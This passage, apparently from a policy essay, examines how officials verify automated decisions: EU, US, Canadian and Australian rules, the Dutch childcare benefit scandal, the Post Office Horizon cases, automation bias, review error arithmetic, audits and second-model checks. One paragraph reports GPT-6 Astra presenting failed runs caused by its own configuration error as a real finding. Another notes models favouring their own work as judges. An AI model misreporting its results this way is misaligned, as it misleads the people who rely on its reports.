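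| Australia's Privacy Act, as amended in 2024 | No one has to check individual decisions | Agencies must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially assists | Action by the privacy regulator, including financial penalties |

The EU rules are the most detailed, but officials do not have to follow most of them yet. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, immigration and access to public benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

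When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for policing, immigration and border control, so the exemption covers many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

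A second person may also add little. Three people at the Detroit police agreed on Porcha Woodruff's photo, but they were all comparing faces that the software had already found to be similar. Article 14 requires two people to confirm the match but does not expressly require evidence from outside the system.

Article 26 partly fills this gap. When police search recorded images, they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the software's output alone. But a line-up that includes the software's candidate might count as additional evidence, so Detroit's requirement of independent evidence is stronger.

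The American memorandum, from the White House budget office, is dated 3 April 2025, the day after Fox sent most of the termination notices. It covers systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects, including effects on access to government programmes. DOGE's use of ChatGPT would arguably have qualified. Agencies had a year to put the required safeguards in place, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

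The memorandum does not give the public a right to sue. It might still matter in a negligence claim if its instructions were as specific and binding as Berkovitz requires, but an instruction to provide suitable human oversight is probably too general. An agency's own manual could be specific enough if it required staff to open the wage record before sending any debt letter.

Canada's directive is clearer about who decides. Departments use a questionnaire to score each system on matters such as how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed. Software may decide alone if the score falls in the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a human must make the final decision, and a named senior official is responsible for the department's compliance. The directive is less clear about what the person deciding must read, so a hurried official who follows every recommendation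 might satisfy its wording.

Australia has moved more slowly on the checks themselves. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in late 2024. Its AI policy, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to make someone accountable for each significant use.

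The new disclosure duty in the Privacy Act, which starts on 10 December 2026, will help people find out that software played a part in a decision about them. People who received Robodebt notices often had to work this out for themselves. But an agency could describe a system like Robodebt accurately in its privacy policy and still send out the same false debt notices.

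## Leaving errors for the affected person to find

Someone who receives a false debt notice can usually appeal, and many agencies rely on appeals to find their mistakes. They act on the software's output and review a case only if the person objects. An appeal can therefore work as verification, and the person doing the checking often knows the facts better than any official. An appeal can repair harm afterwards, but it prevents harm only if the agency waits for the outcome before it takes the money or stops the payment.

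### What an appeal needs

People cannot appeal against a decision they don't know about. When Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud, many of them were in this position. People also need reasons specific enough to answer. "We have no receipt for March" is much easier to deal with than "your claim is incomplete".

They then need records, either their own or the agency's. Robodebt made recipients explain old income figures, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before. Getting documents from a former employer or childminder takes time, so a short deadline can cause someone with a good case to lose. Finally, people need money for advice and to live on while they wait, so an agency that stops someone's main income makes its decision harder to challenge.

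### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits, 1,000 of them by mistake. If only 5% of the people wrongly affected appeal, and they all win, the agency loses 50 cases, or 0.5% of its decisions. A second agency stops 10,000 benefits and makes only 100 mistakes, but half of the people affected appeal and win. It also loses 50 cases:

10% wrong × 5% appeal = 0.5% overturned

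1% wrong × 50% appeal = 0.5% overturned

The first agency makes ten times as many mistakes, but the appeal figures look the same. To find out how many mistakes it makes, an agency has to examine decisions nobody challenged. If nobody else appealed, a random sample of 200 such decisions would contain about 19 mistakes at the first agency and one at the second.

Appeal rates can be very low. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), a risk model selected almost 93,000 benefit applications for manual review. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of these cases. These decisions led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, so at most about 6% of the people who lost money objected.

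### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The department of the Dutch tax authority that pays rent and childcare benefits used the model from 2013 to 2019. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that staff had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff reviewed every childcare application that scored above 0.8.

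One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough on its own to trigger a review. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depended on living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The department removed the nationality indicator in 2018, when it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The regulator later ruled that using it had been unnecessary and discriminatory.

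The official who reviewed an application could not see which indicators had raised its score. She could check the application against the law, but she could not test the model's reasoning or tell the parent what had caused the suspicion.

The department's own official study shows how little contact it had with some parents. Caseworkers examined 100 childcare cases in which staff had stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. The department had written to 92 of the parents for information and received no complete reply from 88. It sent a reminder to only six of those 88, although the law required one before it could stop the benefit. Thirty of the 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded. The government later recognised 35 of the 100 as victims of the scandal, but that status reflects how the department treated them overall and does not prove that the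 decision in the study was wrong.

The model was only part of the problem. When a separate team suspected a childminding agency of fraud, the department stopped payments to all the parents who used it before investigating them individually. Its software could not suspend a payment, so staff cancelled the benefit for the rest of the year. Documents from the period refer to an "80/20" split, in which the approach would be right in 80% of cases and would harm innocent people in the other 20%. The department therefore expected many errors and left parents to prove they were among the 20%.

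Parents had difficulty proving their case because a missing timesheet, contract or receipt could cancel their right to a whole year's benefit, even if the childminder was to blame. For example, a mother who received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the full €10,000.

Appealing did not help with this, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the law required full repayment and overturned lower-court rulings that disagreed. It did not change its position until October 2019, when it decided that the department had to consider whether a repayment was proportionate. Until then, a parent with all but one document in order could explain the gap honestly and still lose.

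The study found no evidence that staff treated applications selected by the model more harshly than those selected in other ways. The model selected about 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were later recognized as victims. It mainly influenced who faced the harsh rules, and foreign parents were more likely to face them.

### The parliamentary reports and compensation

A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the speech presenting the report, committee chair Van Dam (2020) said that the authorities had treated parents as fraudsters when many had made at most administrative mistakes. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month.

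A second, broader inquiry reported in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. Those branches include the courts, which had heard the parents' appeals, and parliament, which was supposed to supervise the ministers.

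More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, according to the official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, and the government had assessed almost all of them by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, and the average was about €40,400, according to Eerste Kamer (2026). The total had passed €1.7 billion by then. A flat minimum will overcompensate some parents, but it spares parents from documenting every loss to the same government that had penalised them for missing documents.

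### Why prosecutors did not charge the tax authority

In May 2020 two junior finance ministers reported their own tax authority to prosecutors. They suspected discrimination and *knevelarij*, a form of extortion in which an official demands money he knows is not owed. The prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) explained in *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021) why it would not investigate.

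On extortion, prosecutors reasoned that the officials could not have known that parents did not owe the money, because the Council of State was ruling that parents owed it. The judgments that had made appeals hopeless also protected the officials. On discrimination, prosecutors accepted that foreign parents had been more likely to face a check, but saw no sign that officials had then judged their entitlement more strictly. This distinction is weak because a check can cost someone a year's benefit over a receipt.

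The prosecutors added that Dutch law would have prevented a trial anyway. In the Volkel case (1994), about kerosene that had polluted the soil of an air base, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state is immune from criminal prosecution because it acts in the general interest and ministers answer to parliament for what it does. In the Pikmeer case (1996), the court extended a public body's immunity to officials who direct its unlawful acts while carrying out a statutory task. A lower court went further in 2012, after officials had understated the amount of asbestos on the ship Otapan. It held that they shared the state's immunity because they had been doing their job, believed they were serving the public interest and had not sought personal gain. Members of parliament proposed a bill to abolish the immunity of public bodies, but the Senate rejected it in 2015.

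The complainants took the refusal to the Hague Court of Appeal. Van Rij and De Vries (2022) told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* that the court found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had committed criminal discrimination between 2013 and 2019, while it was using a register of suspected fraudsters. The court still rejected the complaint because the authority was immune, and no further appeal was possible.

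The immunity applies only to prosecution. Courts could still cancel decisions, the data protection authority fined the department, and the government paid compensation. But the test is whether officials believed, and were entitled to believe, that they were acting in the public interest, not whether they checked that a particular parent owed the money.

The case for this immunity depends on politicians holding the state to account. A cabinet did resign, but only after years of harm, and the 2024 inquiry found that parliament was among the institutions that had failed. Prosecuting a minister for an official crime is no easier, because only the government or the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, can order it, according to the house's papers for a 2026 reform bill.

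### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The subpostmasters who ran local post offices in Britain were less able to check for errors than the Dutch parents, who could look for their own receipts. They had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu-supplied system that sometimes showed losses that had never happened. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on evidence from Horizon. Parliament quashed convictions of this kind by statute in May 2024.

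Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an English court could not accept a computer-generated document as evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, as the Law Commission had recommended in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it may not have been. The party relying on the document must then prove that the computer was reliable, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

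Under this rule, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could raise one, such as Fujitsu's log of known errors. A subpostmaster could say that she had not taken the money and that the figures must be wrong, but because a thief would say the same, her denial was weak evidence of an error.

In Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall on Horizon as a real loss and expecting defendants to show otherwise. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

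People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. The head of the Law Society of England and Wales thinks it contributed to the convictions, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The government has blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. The presumption and these failures probably both contributed. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption if they had seen the error log. Without the presumption, the Post Office would have had to prove that Horizon was reliable, but it might have misled the courts about its reliability too.

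Reform has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. More than four years later, the ministry asked the public whether the presumption was still suitable. It suggested that any change should cover only software-generated evidence, including accounts, automated fraud detection and AI output, and exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The research project Probable Futures replied that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that systems that generate evidence are reliable. The ministry worries that proving this for every device would delay trials.

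The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government that launched it left office in 2026. The ministry still says on its website that it will publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

### When relying on appeals is reasonable

The best argument for appeals is that agencies cannot check everything by hand. The Dutch benefits department expects to pay 8.3 million benefits to more than 6 million households in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Appeals direct staff time to cases where someone has noticed a problem, and that person may supply a fact that no database contains. In the department's full sample of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. Most of these complaints were evidently justified, though some parents may have succeeded only because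 they sent documents they had not sent before.

However, appeals cost the agency little partly because the affected person does the work of finding errors. Relying on appeals also rewards the agency for communicating badly. If its letters are confusing or go to the wrong address, fewer people appeal, so it spends less on appeals and appears more accurate.

Suppose a council uses software to check tax discounts for people who live alone, and it flags a resident who may now live with a partner. The council writes to her to explain why the software flagged her, gives her two months to reply and keeps the discount in place until then. If she doesn't answer, it sends a reminder by another route before it acts. It also investigates a random sample of cases that got no reply. Relying on her to correct a mistake seems reasonable, because she knows who lives with her, the sum is small and the council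 can easily repay it.

The same procedure would be much harder to defend if the council were stopping her only income, because she could lose her home after missing one letter. Relying on a later challenge is even worse for an arrest, because an appeal can't undo a night in a cell. Where the agency holds the evidence, as the Post Office did, it has to hand over the system's error records before it can fairly expect anyone to find the fault.

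Officials also have to act on the appeals they lose. If a tribunal rejects the method behind one debt, as tribunals did repeatedly with Robodebt, the agency should look for other debts calculated the same way without waiting for each person to complain. Officials cannot rely on appeals to correct a harsh rule that the courts are enforcing. Before 2019, a Dutch caseworker who saw a family lose €10,000 over €200 could not expect the Council of State to put it right. She could only report the problem to her managers, who could ask the minister to change the law.

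## What human checking catches and when it stops helping

An agency that relies on appeals finds an error only after someone has received the wrong decision. An official could instead read every output before it takes effect. Whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on how many wrong outputs she catches and how many correct ones she rejects.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, as the FBI team leader said he did when his GPS device took him to the wrong house. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem, such as a fraudulent claim, because the software did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers both.

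In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency (monitoring a machine too little). They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, they thought inattention was central to both problems.

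People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system is generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Staff in a busy benefits office with reliable software work under the first two conditions all day.

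Better advice can make the final decision worse. For a 2022 paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one because they put in less effort and followed the AI's recommendations more automatically.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice from a language model can mislead even trained users. The researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They put deliberate errors into the advice that half the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. They probably caught many of the errors, since accepting all of them should have lowered their scores much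 further. But they still did worse than colleagues with sound advice, even though they knew how such systems fail and had only six cases to consider.

### Which advice officials accept

Civil servants in a Dutch experiment were no more likely to follow a prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, was the last of three that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023.

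This is good evidence against the idea that officials place special trust in computers. It is weaker evidence that they check enough, because someone can defer too much to both algorithms and experts. Participants were also given the contradictory evidence, whereas a caseworker usually has to find it.

The second experiment, which did not involve civil servants, found a different bias. Participants were more likely to accept a low prediction for a teacher from an ethnic minority that is often negatively stereotyped, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefit scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

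*'Just like I thought'* found that police officers in another Dutch experiment were also selective, trusting and following a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. A reviewer like this will catch errors that surprise her but miss those that fit her expectations, as the police in Birmingham missed errors in claims about Maccabi fans. For the same reason, an official who suspects a claimant of lying is a poor check on a high fraud score.

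### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. When half of the images contained one, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports, even though the targets were no harder to see.

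Researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests, so it also reflects how well the testers hid things.

Boredom may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to be careful will do little, and shorter sessions or more varied work might help more.

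Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies. Neither slowing people down nor having two people search together helped. The only remedy that worked was mixing in short bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms. The failure of paired searching casts doubt on rules that require two people to confirm a match, although two people who work separately may do better than a pair who share the task.

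A specific check should hold up better than a general review as software improves and errors become rarer. A caseworker told to open the payroll record and compare two figures will probably notice a difference even if she has not seen one for weeks. If the manual only tells her to "review" a ten-page summary, she has to look for an unknown error that is rarely there, much as a baggage screener does when searching an image. However, a specific check will only find the kind of error its designer had in mind.

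### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also create errors by rejecting correct outputs. Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. After the review, the share of decisions that are wrong is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the wrong outputs that the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct outputs that she changes. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, and its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong outputs and reject 1% of the correct ones:

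| Error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 950 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 990 | 1,390 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 999 | 1,039 |

The review prevents about 2,000 errors when the error rate is 5%, but adds 390 when it is 1%. The reviewers are equally good at both rates, but at 1% there are fewer errors for them to catch and more correct outputs for them to wrongly change. If d is the share of errors they catch and f is the share of correct outputs they wrongly change, the review stops helping when the error rate falls below f ÷ (d + f), which here is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%.

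The calculation assumes that each output is a yes or no, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right decision. It also assumes that reviewers perform equally well at every error rate and that nobody checks their decisions. It leaves out the cost of review and counts every error as equally harmful.

That last assumption is often wrong. Suppose the outputs are demands for debts. If the reviewer misses a wrong one, someone gets a bill for money she doesn't owe. If the reviewer rejects a correct one, the state doesn't collect money it is owed. At an error rate of 1%, the review still does more good than harm if a false demand is more than 1.65 times as bad as an uncollected debt, and many people would think it is. At 0.1%, a false demand would have to be about 17 times as bad.

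The balance shifts the other way if the software approves disability payments. A reviewer who wrongly rejects an approval takes away income that the software had correctly granted to a disabled person, while one who misses an error lets the state overpay someone. Review of approvals therefore needs a much lower false override rate than review of debts.

The false override rate matters a great deal when errors are rare, because it applies to nearly all cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the review helps as long as they reject fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct outputs. Reviewers who rarely see an error may become slower to reject anything, which lowers both the detection rate and the false override rate. If they caught only 40% of wrong outputs but rejected only 0.2% of correct ones, the review would reduce wrong decisions from 1,000 to 798 per 100,000.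 An agency therefore cannot tell whether its review helps without measuring both rates.

It can also stop reviewers from changing an output on their own. In the 1% example, they reject 1,590 outputs, and 990 of those were correct. Suppose a colleague compares each rejected case with independent evidence, restores 90% of the correct outputs and mistakenly restores 5% of the wrong ones. Errors then fall to 529:

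400 missed + 30 mistakenly restored + 99 still wrongly rejected = 529

This roughly halves the original number of errors, and the colleague has to look at fewer than 2% of the cases.

### Rules that ask for more than people can do

Many governments adopted human oversight without measuring any of this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies were based on the assumption that people could do this effectively, but the evidence he reviewed suggested they could not. He also argued that such rules make faulty systems look safer than they are and let agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the person overseeing the algorithm. He proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and that the public should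 be able to review the evidence.

Working conditions are part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. Human review is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, including the White House's National Policy Framework, Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

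Green's conclusion, like Selbst's argument about errors that users cannot foresee, is stronger for predictions than for facts that officials can look up. In HMRC's pilot, for example, staff had a specific check to carry out and payroll records that did not come from the matching software. Green's demand for evidence suits both predictions and facts that can be looked up, because an agency that had tested its reviewers would know which situation it was in.

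### Random audits

An agency can learn its error rate without reading every case. It picks decisions at random, and experienced staff investigate each one thoroughly. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If the auditors find no errors in 3,000 cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit. With no errors in 300 cases, the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%.

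If the auditors find nine errors in 3,000 cases, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.3%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.14% and 0.57%. That is precise enough to compare with the break-even point in the example above. At the $8 per check from the Hand formula example, auditing 3,000 cases would cost $24,000, compared with $800,000 for checking all 100,000. Even a thorough audit at $80 per case would cost $240,000, much less than checking every case at $8.

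The auditors must be able to recognise an error. If they catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an error rate below about 0.17% rather than 0.1%, and the agency would need to check 5,000 cases to support the lower figure. They should also reach their own answer before they see the software's, or automation bias will affect the audit too. They need independent evidence, since an audit that only compared Robodebt notices with the tax office's figures would have found almost no errors.

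A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Finding no errors among those 30 does not rule out an error rate of nearly 10% in that group. An agency with reason to worry about a group should take a separate, larger sample of it. It should also sample again after it changes the software, the data or the procedure, as the gap between HMRC's pilot and its rollout showed.

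Audits do little for people whose cases nobody samples. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 100 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and a sample of 3,000 will include three of them on average. Audits are most useful for finding a faulty process, which the agency can then fix for everyone.

### Planted errors

An agency can measure how well reviewers catch errors by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong into their work. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If an agency plants 100 false debts and the reviewers catch 60, their detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the agency also mixes in files that auditors have confirmed as correct, it can measure the false override rate too.

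Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the agency wants reviewers to see an error in 5% of cases, it would have to add about 4,200 cases with planted errors to every 100,000 real ones. Wolfe and colleagues used a similar remedy successfully, combining bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Here, more false alarms would mean that reviewers reject more correct outputs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a related technique, but describes the effect as particularly stubborn in earlier attempts to reduce it.

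The test measures reviewers' skill accurately only if the planted debts resemble real errors. If they have obvious faults, such as a misspelt name, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the agency will overestimate their skill. The agency should therefore copy errors that audits or appeals have already uncovered. It cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of, so a perfect score would not have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's method. It also has to remove every planted case before any letter goes out, or the test will harm a real person.

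### A second model

Another option is to have a second AI model decide each case separately and to send an official only the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose each model gets 1% of 100,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in only about 10 cases (1% of 1%). The official will see the other 990 or so cases that the first model gets wrong, because the models will disagree on them.

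Models often make the same mistakes. If the second model is also wrong in 400 of the 1,000 cases that the first gets wrong, and the two agree on those 400, no official sees them. The models disagree on 1,200 cases, and the first model is wrong in half of these. The official is still much better off than if she had to read everything, because she can spend about 80 times as long on each case and is less likely to miss errors when they are common. If she decided 90% of the 1,200 correctly, 520 errors would remain, down from 1,000.

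Models from different companies share some mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On one four-dimensional problem, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used formulas from a published paper that are valid only in five dimensions. Without web access, those two models and DeepSeek, another Chinese model, all measured lengths where the problem called for areas. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, but the researchers also found that the more accurate models were especially likely to err together.

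A weaker model used as a checker may add little except false alarms. In the physics test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, and DeepSeek solved 27 of those 49. As a check on Astra, DeepSeek would have wrongly flagged 22 correct answers. It could not have corrected Astra's one mistake, because no model solved that problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46, would have wrongly flagged only three.

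Models can also be biased judges. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. The second model should come from a different company and work out its own answer before it sees the first model's. Giving it different evidence helps even more. Two models that average the same annual income will agree on every false debt, even if neither makes an error, but a model that reads payslips may disagree with them.

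### How reliable current models are

Current models are very reliable at some well-defined problems. Astra got 98% of the physics problems right, for under $3 a problem. Each problem had a single answer that the model could not guess or look up, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. A benefit calculation with complete and correct facts is much simpler, so there is little reason to doubt that the best models can do the arithmetic.

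Some of the other models' mistakes would matter in a benefits office. Opus got one problem wrong because it used starting values from a related paper instead of the ones given in the question. A model might likewise apply a standard rule to a claimant whose file describes an exception. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. An agency that applied one wrong setting to every file would have the same problem on a larger scale.

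Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra was right each time. If the experts had overruled it, they would have replaced several correct answers with wrong ones and corrected at most one real mistake. Since experts who knew the subject well and had worked out the answers in advance mistook correct answers for wrong ones, a caseworker with a few minutes per file could easily do so too. A disagreement is a good reason to recheck the evidence, but it is not enough to show that the software is wrong.

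Models do less well at open-ended work. Epoch AI tests them on its own tasks and marks the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

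A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements on a marking list, not that 65% of the tasks were done properly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in its October test if an employee had submitted it. They had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

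In one failure in the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Michigan's software had made a similar mistake when it treated unanswered forms as proof of fraud. Someone reading Astra's conclusion would not have seen the problem without checking how it had set up the experiment.

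Errors like this are harder to catch than an invented court case. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's results. If Mollick is right, checkers will tend to catch a smaller share of the errors as models make fewer of them, because the obvious mistakes will disappear first.

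### Why a benchmark score is not an agency's error rate

An agency might hope to skip the audit and use a published score. The simplest reason not to is that its cases differ from the test's. Suppose a model gets 1% of cases wrong for people with steady jobs and 20% for people with irregular work. If 5% of the test cases involve irregular work, the model's error rate on the test is about 2%. If 40% of the agency's claimants have irregular work, it is 8.6%:

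0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

The tests may not cover the agency's work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks. They left out government because they wanted to measure the fields where the most advanced models will have the greatest effect. The benchmark covers law and finance, but a model that can analyse a merger may still misread a housing benefit claim.

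High scores on one test also do not guarantee high scores on another. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. An agency that chose between them by the index would have missed this gap.

How an agency sets up a model also affects its results. In the physics test, GLM solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Much of that gap came from the single sign error that spread through the linked problems. Chandra and colleagues ran the full test only once for each agent at each level of access, so another run might have avoided the error. An agency adds its own instructions, databases and old software, any of which can introduce errors that the model's developer never saw.

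Some tests have faulty answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-marked the answers to leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to assess the other four. A model can look worse than it is if the answer key is wrong, or better than it is if the answers have leaked.

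Many scores also come from too few questions to show that errors are rare. One mistake in 50 suggests an error rate of 2%, but even if the 50 physics problems were a random sample of an agency's cases, the true rate could be from below 0.1% to nearly 11%. In the example with 100,000 decisions, that means fewer than 100 wrong decisions or more than 10,000. The same review would add errors if the true rate were at the low end of that range and prevent thousands if it were at the high end.

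## Which standard of verification should apply

Courts and legislatures have not settled how much checking an official must do before acting on automated advice. According to SCL, England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by public bodies, and judicial review is not well suited to examining them. In *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, the New Zealand Law Commission announces a review, partly because agencies assess the legal risks separately, which can expose the state to liability and make agencies too cautious.

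The law could require officials to check every output, or to check more when the stakes are high and checking is easy. It could let them rely on a system that their agency has tested and keeps auditing. Or it could make the state compensate people for wrong decisions, however careful everyone was. Three situations show how these standards differ:

- Software correctly applies a debt formula that has no basis in law, as in Robodebt.
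- A face match identifies a man as someone else, but he is carrying a valid driving licence in his own name, as Jason Killinger was in Reno.
- A language model writes a briefing with 400 factual claims, two of which are wrong but look as plausible as the rest (an invented example).

### Checking every output

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) argues that US agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the results. If officials cannot practically tell whether an output is accurate, the model may be unsuitable for the task. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (Ascher and Lewis) opposes the kind of review in a DOGE plan to rescind federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

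In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, said they would use AI for a first pass through recorded evidence. They would still watch all the recordings themselves, partly to catch what the software had missed.

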